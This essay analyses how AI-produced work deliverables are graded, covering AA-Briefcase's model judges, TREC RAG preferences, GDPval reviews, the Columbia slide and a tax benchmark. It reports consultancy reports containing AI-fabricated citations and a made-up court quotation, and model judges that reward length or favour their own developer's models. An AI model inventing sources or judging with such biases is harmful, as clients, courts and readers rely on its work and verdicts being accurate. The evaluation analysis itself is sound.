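The judges are all AI models. Artificial Analysis uses Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for the checks. Since September 2026 it has used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash for the comparisons. It calls each trio a panel, but only one of the three decides each check or comparison. The same judge always handles a given check, so a lenient judge helps every model being tested equally.

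When judges mark the checks, they see the deliverable but not the source files. They can recognise a wrong figure if the check gives the right one. A check for "£421,000" would let them catch the swapped digits in the charity's report, but a wrong figure that no check mentions would probably go unnoticed.

### What the separate scores revealed

At launch, Claude Fable 5 led on the checks and on analysis, and tied with Claude Opus 4.8 for the lead on presentation. The top results showed no sign of a trade-off between correctness and presentation. But Fable 5 met every check on only 3% of tasks, about three of the 91, and on 31 tasks no model passed more than half the checks. Comparisons alone would have shown that Fable 5 was ahead, but not that nearly all its deliverables failed at least one check.

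The two leaders on presentation also inspected their own work most often. Fable 5 turned its files into images and checked them about 21 times per task, and Opus 4.8 did so about 12 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. Better models may simply do more of everything, but GPT-5's gain from OpenAI's formatting prompt also suggests that inspection helps. It could improve presentation without changing correctness, because looking at a page can reveal overlapping text but not an incorrect total.

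In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of other leading models on presentation, but Sol passed 41.8% of the checks, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 51% for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the new Claude Opus 5 led on the checks and on analysis, but not on presentation.

This is the reverse of what OpenAI reported in GDPval, where Claude stood out for looks and GPT-5 for accuracy. It also differs from Model ML's August results, in which Opus 5 was slightly ahead of Sol on slide layout. The models' reputations for polish or accuracy evidently depend a lot on the tasks and the judges.

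A weaker model, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, did better on presentation than on analysis. Artificial Analysis' *How Thinking Machines Lab’s Inkling performs on agentic knowledge work* (2026) reports Elo ratings of 863 for presentation and 764 for analysis, and a pass rate of 19.3% on the checks. The combined Elo scale sets GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort to 1000. If the presentation and analysis scales do the same, Inkling should score about 31% in presentation comparisons against GPT-5.5 and 20% in analysis comparisons.

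Inkling therefore trailed on both correctness and presentation, but by less on presentation. The 99-point gap could mean that Inkling is relatively good at layout or that GPT-5.5 is relatively bad at it. Inkling's pass rate is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on how other models performed, and Inkling failed about four in five checks.

### The December ranking

By early December 2026, Anthropic held the top six places in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was rated 1811, Claude Opus 5.5 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 1781, each plus or minus about 10 points. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, at 1729, was the highest-rated model from another developer, and no OpenAI model was in the top 15. The ranking gives only the combined rating, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet 5.5 leads because its work is more often right or because it looks better.

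These ratings aren't comparable with July's, because Artificial Analysis changed the formula in September. It now uses a Crowd-BT model, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for judges who sometimes pick the weaker deliverable. In its usual form,

P(judge prefers A) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

where p is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A wins and η is the judge's reliability. If p is 80% and η is 0.9, the judge prefers A 74% of the time. The ordinary model would take that 74% at face value and put A 182 Elo points ahead. Crowd-BT recovers the 80% and puts A 241 points ahead.

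The correction accounts for random errors, but not for a judge who consistently mistakes polish for rigour, because that judge's verdicts look reliable.

### Can model judges keep the parts separate?

Kimi K3's results are fairly good evidence that the judges don't just give one overall impression twice. The website Tabbit, citing Artificial Analysis, reports ratings of 1754 for analysis and 1471 for presentation. A strong halo effect would have pulled the analysis rating down closer to the presentation rating, though a small effect could still be present.

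The wording of the analysis question is a bigger concern. The question is which deliverable is "more thorough", and adding pages is an easy way to look thorough. The checks already credit a deliverable for finding requirements hidden in the files, so one that covers more can earn credit twice for the same material.

The question also combines thoroughness, rigour and support. A judge who compares a long, loosely argued memo with a short, tightly argued one has to decide which quality matters most, and judges may differ. AACSB's *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026) reports weaker agreement between scorers of students' work on a criterion that combined several qualities. The effect was small in live use, though, where faculty left about 90% of AI scores on that criterion unchanged, compared with up to 92% on the others. Splitting the question would still be an easy improvement.

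Token counts can't show whether longer deliverables are rated higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash generated slightly more tokens per task than Fable 5 and rated about 720 points lower overall, but those counts include reasoning that doesn't appear in the finished file. Artificial Analysis could test this directly by applying style control for page count to the analysis verdicts.

Using judges from three companies reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. Suppose each judge raises the win rate of its own company's models by 9 percentage points. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each get their own company's judge about a third of the time, so they gain about 3 points on average, while models from Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot gain nothing. Against an equally good opponent, 3 points are worth about 21 Elo points, twice the margin of error on the leaderboard. Anthropic would still have been first in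 December without this gain, but the bias could change the order of models further down.

### Should the scores be recombined?

The headline rating recombines the three parts, so presentation still counts towards it. Artificial Analysis includes the checks by turning their pass rates into synthetic matches between models and picking each winner by a fixed rule.

Suppose the charity's two reports are scored on ten checks. The plain report passes all ten, and the neat one fails only the check on the total. The plain report wins on the checks, the neat one wins on presentation, and the judge calls the analysis a tie. If the three parts count equally, the reports tie overall. They would still tie if the neat report failed five checks, as long as the rule counts only which report passed more.

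The July results suggest that this matters in practice. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 passed almost the same share of checks, 41.8% and 42.3%. Yet Sol's combined rating was 113 points higher (1501 to 1388), which is an expected score of about 66% against Sonnet 5. Sol was strongest on presentation, though some of its lead may have come from analysis. It was only 42 points behind Kimi K3, which passed 51% of checks.

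There are still good reasons to publish a combined score. Buyers have to choose one model, and most want work that is both correct and presentable. A fixed formula also stops each developer from treating the part it won as the one that matters. When every model fails most of the checks on a task, the comparisons can still show which attempt is the better starting point.

One formula can't suit every buyer, as the charity's donor handout and board report showed, and anyone who sees only the combined score can't apply their own weights. Publishing the three separate scores next to it for every model would address most of this with almost no extra work.

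Another option is a gate, where a serious enough failure removes all credit for everything else. Artificial Analysis already uses gates in other benchmarks. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a deliverable gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, and it gets full credit only if every judge passes it on every criterion. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests how models use routine office software, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks something it should have left alone.

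Requiring a perfect score wouldn't work well on AA-Briefcase. Even Fable 5 would have received credit on only about three tasks at launch, and a ranking based on so few would be mostly noise. It would be better to withhold credit only for errors that make a deliverable unusable, such as a wrong total in a regulatory filing. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, similarly gives a zero for failing any "blocking" check and deducts less for other failures. The main difficulty is getting experts to agree on which errors should result in a zero.

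### When people preferred the report that covered less

TREC RAG 2026, an evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, also kept its checklist separate from its preference comparisons, but people made those comparisons. Entrants built AI systems that searched a collection of about 563 million documents and wrote reports of up to 1,024 words with citations.

In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe the seven systems their Australian team entered. NIST's assessors compared reports from two of these systems with reports from other systems. One of the two used GLM-5, an open-weight model, and the other GPT-5.6 Sol. Separately, a model judge counted how many of the required points each report fully supported. For the Batch 2 coverage figures below, people wrote the lists of points.

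| | GLM-5 system | GPT-5.6 Sol system |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, 17 topics: vital points covered | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Batch 1: all points covered | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| Batch 1: rating from human preferences | 1213 | 1063 |
| Batch 2, 25 topics: vital points covered | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| Batch 2: all points covered | 60.5% | 70.2% |
| Batch 2: rating from human preferences | 1049 | 1125 |

In Batch 1 the assessors preferred the GLM-5 system, even though it covered fewer points. It did better on 13 of the 17 topics, a difference that would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.006). On a question about school safety, GLM-5 covered a third of the required points and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the Sol system covered 83% and won six of 14.

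These assessors may not have been choosing less accurate work, because coverage doesn't measure accuracy. A report can leave out a required point and still be right about everything it includes. The average gap in Batch 1 was also small, and the assessors may not have noticed it on most topics.

A preference for length would have favoured the Sol reports, which were longer on 15 of the 17 topics and averaged 951 words against 805 for the GLM-5 reports. The assessors' preference for the GLM-5 system was also not clearly related to the difference in length from topic to topic (a correlation of −0.15, p = 0.56).

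However, the test of length is weak. With only 17 topics, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4. The word limit also kept the reports similar in length. An 18% difference is small next to the fourfold difference between ChatGPT's answers and the physicians' in the study by Ayers and colleagues. The assessors could have somewhat favored longer reports and still preferred the GLM-5 reports for other reasons.

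One of those reasons may be that the GLM-5 reports were easier to read. Zendel and colleagues scored the reports with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the years of schooling needed to read a text. The GLM-5 reports averaged 15.7 and the Sol reports 22.2. Most of the gap comes from sentence length, which averaged 22 words in the GLM-5 reports and 35 in the Sol reports.

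If ease of reading decided the verdicts, presentation swayed the assessors towards the shorter report. The evidence for this is also thin, because preferences weren't clearly stronger on the topics where readability differed most. The GLM-5 reports were easier to read on every topic, so the data can't separate the effect of readability from that of tone, structure or anything else that consistently distinguished the two systems.

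### Why the preference may have reversed

In Batch 2 the Sol system had the higher human rating, but the difference between the two systems could be due to chance (p = 0.110). If the reversal is real, there are at least two plausible explanations. First, the GLM-5 system was further behind on vital points, by 13 percentage points instead of 4. Second, NIST changed the grading procedure. In Batch 1 the assessors judged the reports as a whole, while in Batch 2 they first used source documents to list what a good report should contain, which would make them more likely to notice what was missing.

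The second explanation, if correct, suggests a low-effort way to make expert graders attend to substance. But the topics changed along with the procedure, so we can't tell from the results which change mattered. Having assessors judge the same reports under both procedures would show whether the procedure made a difference.

A software fault also contributed to the GLM-5 system's worse results. On one topic, about rules for using AI in hiring, the system wrote a 922-word draft. Its review stage then called for a citation in the opening sentence, the model returned only that sentence, and the software submitted those 21 words as the whole report. That report lost all eight comparisons. Without that topic, the gap on vital points would shrink from 13 percentage points to about 10.

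### Checklists and model judges can reward length too

The TREC results weaken the claim that graders simply reward length, but longer reports on the same topic still tended to cover more of the checklist's points. The correlation between length and coverage averaged 0.42 in Batch 1 and 0.72 for the software-generated lists in Batch 2. HealthBench's unadjusted score has a similar weakness, so replacing human preferences with a checklist could increase the reward for length.

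Model judges may reward it even more. Before submitting, Zendel and colleagues had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compare six of their systems with the organisers' baseline on all 119 topics. The table lists the results with each system's average report length and official Batch 1 coverage.

| System | Average words | Win rate, ties as half | Vital points covered, Batch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
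| sol-research-first | 937 | 91.2% | 89.2% |
| sol-default | 883 | 90.3% | 79.0% |
| brief-hybrid | 834 | 84.9% | 89.2% |
| brief-base | 830 | 83.6% | 82.4% |
| facets | 613 | 11.3% | 83.1% |
| facetrag | 389 | 0.0% | 60.0% |

The longer a system's reports were, the more often it won, without exception. The facets system covered slightly more of the vital points than brief-base and sol-default did, but its reports were shorter and it won only 11.3% of the time. Quality may explain part of this, because facets and facetrag used weaker models than the other four systems, and facets did worse than those four on the Batch 2 topics. But reports with such similar coverage are unlikely to have differed in quality as much as they did in win rate.

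The results also depended on the judge. On one set of 20 topics, a system from the same team won 45.0% of comparisons when Luna judged and 17.5% when GPT-5.6 Sol did. Sol is one of the three judges that now decide which AA-Briefcase deliverable is "more thorough".

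## When presentation is part of the job

AA-Briefcase scores presentation separately so that graders don't mistake good presentation for good analysis. For some tasks, though, the client specifies how the work should be presented, and a grader who ignored that would not be grading the task the client set.

### A manual for a golf club

In one GDPval task, the worker takes the role of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club's secondary membership, called the hale club, lets incoming and prospective members stay on the property before or while they buy or build a home. The concierge team needs a step-by-step manual for handling these reservations. The request, which Patwardhan and colleagues print in full on their poster, is for a PDF that is "easy to follow, professionally branded, and suitable for both print and digital use".

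The client supplies one file with the steps and another with screenshots, so much of the content exists before the work starts. The client is largely paying for someone to turn it into a document that staff can use. Suppose one manual lists every step correctly but puts all the screenshots at the back, while another puts each screenshot beside its step. A grader who prefers the second manual is applying the client's specification.

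The club also explains that staff will use the manual as an official reference, so that they enter every reservation accurately and consistently. Readable screenshots help them do that, because someone who can't read a field's name may fill in the wrong one. Branding does much less for accuracy, but the club asked for it, so a manual without it is incomplete.

Other GDPval tasks probably make similar demands. To test how models handle vague requests, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing detailed formatting expectations among other details. They also see an advantage in expert grading because graders often consider structure, style and aesthetics as well as correctness.

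### The slide that buried a warning

Presentation can matter even when the client never mentions it, because readers may overlook a crucial fact in a badly organised document. A well-known example comes from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, debris that included insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, Boeing engineers prepared three sets of slides for NASA about the possible damage. NASA officials took the slides to mean that the shuttle was not in danger and did not investigate further. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven crew members.

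The most important slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy official could easily conclude that the engineers had overestimated the damage to the protective tiles, to be on the safe side. Edward Tufte, an expert at Yale on presenting information, went through the slide line by line. In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, he points out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of models for predicting damage, not the damage itself.

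The slide's last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests used to calibrate the model, a 640-fold difference. (Later analysis put the ratio at 400.) The slide sorted 11 short sentences into six levels of headings and bullets, with this comparison near the bottom. It also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect to fatal damage. Tufte proposed a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

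The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes Tufte's analysis and agrees with its main point. In the Board's view, a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it described a threat to life.

This slide might well have passed a rubric, since a grader asked whether it compared the size of the foam with the size of the test pieces would have had to answer yes. Moving that comparison to the top would have changed only the presentation, leaving every figure, claim and recommendation the same, yet it could have changed what the officials understood. Correcting the title would have changed the substance, because the title made a misleading claim.

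It is much less certain that a better slide would have saved the crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managors had turned down the engineers' request for images of the wing and then expected them to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, but the team running the mission spent only three minutes on the subject, and the manager who summarised the briefing aloud left out the uncertainties. The team's leader also seemed to have settled on the conclusion in advance.

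Clear writing elsewhere didn't help either. Tufte found that engineers wrote about the danger in several hundred emails, 90% of them in ordinary paragraphs. The Board found that emails from worried engineers at two NASA centres never reached the team running the mission. A critic in Design Observer (2003) objected that Tufte was again blaming bad information design, as he had for the Challenger disaster. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the slide made a dangerous fact easy to miss in an organisation already inclined to overlook it.

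The Columbia slides also show how format can make weak content look stronger. The engineers described their damage analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who received it thought it rigorous and quantitative. Tufte argues that bullet lists can make thinking look organised. If so, a grader who cared about presentation in the right way might have preferred a plain technical report to the slides. The director of NASA's new safety centre later told engineers to go back to writing engineering reports, according to a 2004 news report reposted in the discussion under Tufte's *New edition of "The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint"* (2003).

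The best format still depends on the reader. In the same discussion, a management consultant said the firm preferred slides even for reports because it expected clients to find them easier to read and refer to them more often.

### Links that let a judge check a citation

Layout can also make it easier to check whether a document is correct. Courts have received many filings that cite cases invented by AI, and a judge who doubts a citation has to look it up. In the National Law Review, the lawyer Oliver Roberts proposed a model rule that would require every pleading, motion and brief filed electronically to include a working link for each case, statute or other authority it cites.

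Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and a clerk needs three minutes to look up each one by hand but 20 seconds to follow a link. Confirming that all 30 exist would take an hour and a half by hand and ten minutes with links. In 15 minutes, the clerk could check all 30 with links but only five by hand. The clerk would still have to read each case to find out whether it supports the argument.

Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* reported that lawyers disagreed about the rule and that it had not come into force. According to eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026), several judges were interested in the proposal, but it would solve only part of the problem because it exempts people without lawyers.

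Florida chose a different approach in May 2026. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026) reports that anyone who signs a court filing there must now vouch that its authorities exist and its citations are accurate, and that courts can punish violators. This gives lawyers a reason to check their work but doesn't make checking easier for the judge. A court could sensibly adopt both approaches.

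A link helps only if it works and leads to the right source. A link that leads nowhere looks the same on the page as one that works, so a grader who gives credit for links should click on some of them. Otherwise the links get credit for looking scholarly, much as irrelevant citations did from the public on Search Arena.

### Four roles of presentation

These examples involve different reasons for rewarding presentation, and there is one more, which is that polish may show that the author took care.

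| Role | Example | What would justify the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stated requirement | The golf club's branding | The client asked for it |
| Aid to understanding | Putting the size of the foam at the top of the slide | Readers grasp the main point more often or more quickly |
| Aid to checking | A working link for each citation | Readers can trace a claim to its source |
| Evidence of care | A tidy report from an unknown author | Authors who take care over layout also take care over facts |

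The same flaw in presentation can hinder understanding and also be evidence about the authors. The Boeing slide, for example, has "cubic inches" written in three different ways. The Board warned that inconsistent units can lead to engineering mistakes, and Tufte added that such inconsistency should make readers worry.

A readable screenshot helps the concierge team whether a person or a model put it there, and a working link is as useful in a brief written by AI as in one written by a lawyer. Who made the document matters only when a grader treats its presentation as evidence of care. A tidy report, for instance, suggests accurate figures only if the kind of author who produces tidy reports also tends to get the figures right.

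### Polish as evidence of care

Suppose half of all authors are careful and half are careless. Careful authors polish 80% of their reports and get 90% of them right. Careless authors polish 30% and get 50% right. Within each group, polished and plain reports are equally likely to be right. If each group writes 100 reports, the results look like this:

| | From careful authors | From careless authors | All reports | Share that are right |
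|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 80, of which 72 are right | 30, of which 15 are right | 110, of which 87 are right | 79% |
| Plain | 20, of which 18 are right | 70, of which 35 are right | 90, of which 53 are right | 59% |
| All | 100, of which 90 are right | 100, of which 50 are right | 200, of which 140 are right | 70% |

A reader who can't check the figures therefore has good reason to trust the polished reports more. In this example, polish is useful evidence only because careful authors polish their reports more often, since polishing doesn't correct any errors.

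Suppose everyone gets a tool that polishes every report without changing its content. All 200 reports are now polished and 140 are still right, so a polished report is right 70% of the time. The reports are no less accurate than before, but readers can no longer use polish to help tell which ones to trust. Someone who still expects 79% of polished reports to be right will be overconfident by 9 percentage points.

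Polish could even become a sign, for a while, that a report is less likely to be right. If only the careless authors adopt the tool, there are 180 polished reports, of which 122 (68%) are right. The 20 plain reports all come from careful authors, and 90% of those reports are right. A grader who still preferred polished work out of habit would then choose the less reliable reports.

The tool could also improve the work by giving authors more time to check it. If careless authors used that time to raise their accuracy from 50% to 70%, then 80% of all reports would be correct, slightly more than the share of polished reports that were correct before the tool, though readers still couldn't use polish to tell which ones were correct.

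Long before AI, layout was an imperfect guide to how carefully work had been done, partly because the person who designs a document often isn't the one who does the analysis. Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* discusses slides that NASA used in 2006 when deciding whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. The slides summarised what was probably more than a billion dollars' worth of work on the foam problem. Tufte thought they looked like the work of a designer with occasional help from an engineer. Every slide carried three logos, many measurements had no units, and about ten slides' worth of space, out of 33, had almost no content. Tufte wrote that such slides could suggest problems with the engineering too. But after reading some of the public documents about the flight, Tufte considered the decision to launch reasonable and would have voted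 for it.

A reader can't assume that the old link between polish and accuracy holds for AI models. OpenAI's formatting prompt removed the black squares from GPT-5's PDFs but included no instruction to recheck calculations, so it was nearly the tool in the example. On AA-Briefcase in July, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked ahead of other leading models on presentation but passed fewer checks than Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3. Polish might still be informative for a particular model if its untidy files also contain more errors, but someone would have to measure this for each model and again after each update.

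GDPval's graders were especially vulnerable to this problem. They had spent years reading colleagues' work, in which polish may have been a fair sign of care, and then had to judge work by people and models side by side. But they also had the source files and time to use them, so they could trace a total to its source instead of guessing from the layout whether it was right.

### Would the client still choose it?

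A simple way to test whether a grader was right to favor presentation is to tell the client about every known error in both deliverables and ask which one they would use as it stands. If the client picks the one the grader preferred, the grader was right, even if it contains more errors.

Suppose the better-looking version of the golf-club manual misspells the name of a form, and the plainer one has no mistakes. The club would probably still choose the better-looking version, because staff will find the form anyway. But if the better-looking version tells staff to enter the arrival date in the departure field, the club should choose the plainer one, whatever it thinks of the branding.

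Required features, clear explanations and working links are still valuable after the client learns about the errors, but signs of care lose their value as evidence, at least about the facts that someone has checked. For example, once the charity's board knows that the total in the neat report is wrong, the neatness is no longer a reason to trust that total.

The words "as it stands" matter because a known error may be easy to fix. Once told about the swapped digits, the board could correct the total in a minute and keep the neat report, which would take far less work than redesigning the plain one. That would be sensible, but someone has to find the error first. The GDPval judge who praised GPT-5.2's layout had noticed minor errors and could have told the client about them. If a grader misses an error, the client is left with the mistake or has to pay a second person to find it.

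Organisers could ask the grader the same question. Suppose a grader originally chose the polished deliverable, and both the grader and the client then learn about the errors:

| Grader's choice now | Client's choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | Polished | The original preference was legitimate |
| Plain | Plain | The grader had missed an error or underestimated it |
| Polished | Plain | The grader values presentation more than the client does |
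| Plain | Polished | The grader missed an error that the client doesn't mind |

This would take less work than the four-way experiment, because organisers could use deliverables and verdicts they already have. They would still need an audit to find the errors, and the results wouldn't show whether the layout had hidden an error or the grader would have missed it anyway.

GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) did something similar with GPT-5 deliverables that graders had ranked below the human's, asking other experts how serious the failures were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", meaning the work was unfit for use or would do harm. In about 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. In the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, the expert found the work acceptable but weaker than the human's.

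The researchers describe this exercise only for GPT-5's losses, but its wins matter more for judging whether graders' preferences are misplaced, because a winning deliverable may still be unfit for use. An auditor could list the errors in a sample of winning deliverables, and the same experts could then rate them on the same scale. If they still rated nearly all of them acceptable, that would be good evidence that graders' taste for presentation does clients little harm.

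The client's answer isn't always the right standard, because other people may rely on the document. A charity might choose a well-designed report that understates its travel costs, even after learning about the error, if it expects the report to make donors give more. In that case, the organisers should ask the donors instead.

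## When a preferred deliverable is not safe to use: audit, tax, law and medicine

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte. The report cost A$440,000 (US$290,000) and included footnotes, a reference list and a separate statement of assurance. Newsday (2025) reported that some of the academic papers it cited did not exist and that it contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

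### An assurance review with invented sources

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had asked Deloitte whether the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, was working as intended. The department's *Documents released under FOI* include the journalist's enquiry that in August alerted officials to the errors. Deloitte's report attributed two books to the author Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and it cited one on five pages. It also gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support advice on modular system design. According to the journalist, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

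Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, had noticed the problems and told the media. Deloitte's staff and the officials who published the report had missed the errors. Rudge's knowledge of the field probably helped, since a specialist is more likely than a civil servant to question an unfamiliar book by an author they know.

Deloitte then told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI only to analyse computer code. It asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. Paoli (2025) reported that Deloitte would give a partial refund.

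Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and said its findings and recommendations hadn't changed. That is plausible, because a test of a computer system needn't depend on a law book. But if the findings hold without these sources, the sources weren't supporting them, and the footnotes made the report look better researched than it was.

The case is weaker evidence that polish misled anyone. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The errors may have gone unnoticed because nobody checked the footnotes, and a plainer report might have been accepted just as easily.

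### Similar cases in 2026

Fortune (2025) reported in November that another Deloitte report, on healthcare for a Canadian province, also cited nonexistent studies. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents. The report appeared to contain numerous AI hallucinations, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026). GPTZero analyzed the report's 45 citations, according to Sherman's *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (2026). GPTZero sells AI detection, so it benefits from such discoveries. In August, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described fabricated citations and fake footnotes in several PwC reports. Bhattacharya's *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (2026) collects five examples of the same problem in governments' own documents.

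These cases don't give an error rate, because nobody has counted how many reports the same organisations published without such errors. They probably also overrepresent fake citations, because they are easier to detect. Anyone can search a library catalogue for a book, but an outsider who doubts a valuation usually can't see the spreadsheet behind it.

That difficulty is why errors matter so much in audit, tax, law and medicine. Shareholders read an auditor's opinion without seeing the evidence, and patients rarely know enough to check a diagnosis, so both rely on the professional to have checked the work. Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, cites recent failures at large firms to support concerns about AI in auditing. The Deloitte case supports a narrower conclusion, that firms shouldn't send out AI work unchecked, because Deloitte was reviewing a welfare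 system, not auditing accounts, and its staff had skipped the check that might have caught the errors.

### How many of GPT-5's deliverables were fit for use?

When new experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost in GDPval, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", which Patwardhan and colleagues reserved for harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

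GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the ratings are typical of all its losses, they can be converted into shares of all its work. The table counts GPT-5's work as fit for use in the 23% of ratings where the new expert preferred it.

| Original verdict | Fit for use | Not fit for use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 lost (61% of verdicts) | 43% | 18% |
| GPT-5 won or tied (39% of verdicts) | Unknown | Unknown |

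The bottom row is unknown because the researchers had only the losing deliverables rated again. If every winning deliverable was fit for use, 18% of GPT-5's work was unfit. If winners were unfit as often as losers, the figure was 29%. Errors that didn't cause a deliverable to lose, such as a wrong total in a well-presented report, would be in the bottom row.

The rating scale may also hide errors in the top row. Its examples of "bad" work are rambling nonsense and irrelevant or incoherent answers. A clear, well-organised tax return with one wrong deduction is none of these, so an expert might call it acceptable even though the client couldn't safely file it. An expert who missed the error would also call it acceptable.

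Even so, the table shows that experts rated many of GPT-5's deliverables as usable though they preferred the human's version. Its win rate was therefore probably lower than the share of its work that was fit for ordinary use.

### How much time checking leaves

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a professional would need if they asked the model first, reviewed the result, and did the task themselves when it wasn't good enough:

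expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time a human needs to do the task alone, and w the model's win rate. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the human, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With w at 39%,

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which makes the professional 404 / 360 = 1.12 times as fast. The saving is 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours.

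Using the win rate for w assumes that winning work can be used as it is and losing work has to be redone from scratch. The formula would be more realistic if w were the share of deliverables fit for use. The next table uses that share for w and keeps everything else the same.

| Share fit for use | Expected time, minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 186 | 2.17 |
| 71% | 231 | 1.75 |
| 39% | 360 | 1.12 |
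| 30% | 396 | 1.02 |
| 28% | 404 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 437 | 0.93 |

The first two rows use the most and least favourable of the estimates above, and suggest that GPT-5 could have saved far more time than its win rate implied. But those estimates depend on a loose standard of "acceptable". In a profession with stricter standards, the share could be much lower, and the speed-up disappears when it falls to

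(M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 = 28%

Asking the model again after a failure doesn't change this threshold, because each attempt takes another 113.5 minutes of generation and review. Extra attempts help models that win more than 28% of the time and hurt those that win less. With no limit on attempts, GPT-5's speed-up rises from 1.12 to 1.39. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and repeated attempts cut its speed-up from 0.87 to 0.46.

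Review also limits how much time a better model can save. Even a perfect model would leave the professional with 113.5 minutes of work. That is a 3.6-fold speed-up, whereas skipping review would make it about 90-fold. As models improve, professionals therefore gain less from further improvements and have more reason to cut the review short.

### When the reviewer misses something

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every unfit deliverable. A reviewer who misses one saves time, because nobody redoes the work. Suppose 71% of deliverables are fit for use and the reviewer catches 30% of the unfit ones. That is close to the share of physicians (5 to 7 out of 20) who dealt adequately with the errors in AI-drafted messages in Biro and colleagues' simulation. The expected time falls from 231 minutes to 149, and the speed-up rises from 1.75 to 2.72. A manager who measured only hours would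 rate this reviewer as more productive, even though about 20% of the deliverables that clients receive would be unfit for use.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which could offset the savings from using GPT-5. At the median wages they used, a task cost $361 to do by hand and $86 to review, and GPT-5 itself cost less than a dollar. With w at 39%, trying GPT-5 first saved roughly $54 per task before counting those mistakes.

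If 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, then about one in 55 of its deliverables (1.8%) was catastrophic. If reviewers catch nine out of ten of these, one still reaches a client in about every 550 tasks. Those 550 tasks save about $30,000 in total, and a single wrong diagnosis or failed lawsuit can easily cost more than that.

This calculation is unfair to GPT-5 because human professionals also make catastrophic mistakes, and only the model's additional ones should count against it. The researchers also left out the time needed to review human work and the possibility that it is bad. If a colleague had to spend 109 minutes checking the human's work too, the speed-up at 39% would rise from 1.12 to 1.20, and the threshold would fall from 28% to 22%.

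The review time is uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues took it from graders who were comparing deliverables, so it may be too long for reading a single one. But it could be far too short for a tax return built from 30 source files.

### Tax work scored on correctness

Scores on a current tax benchmark suggest that AI models still struggle to meet strict standards. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) introduces the benchmark, DAYJOB: Tax, which was released on 27 October 2026. It has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, including draft returns, payroll records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, which cover calculations, evidence, important issues and the finished deliverable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%. Two other Anthropic models came next, with Fable 5.1 passing 9.6% of attempts and Opus 5.5 passing 9.2%.

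An answer can be correct and still be unsafe to use. In one assignment, a client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax, she must have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, but if the sale is delayed past August 2027, she will no longer meet the requirement and could lose the exclusion. OpenAI's Astra assessed both dates correctly but never mentioned the deadline in five attempts, while Opus 5.5 mentioned it every time.

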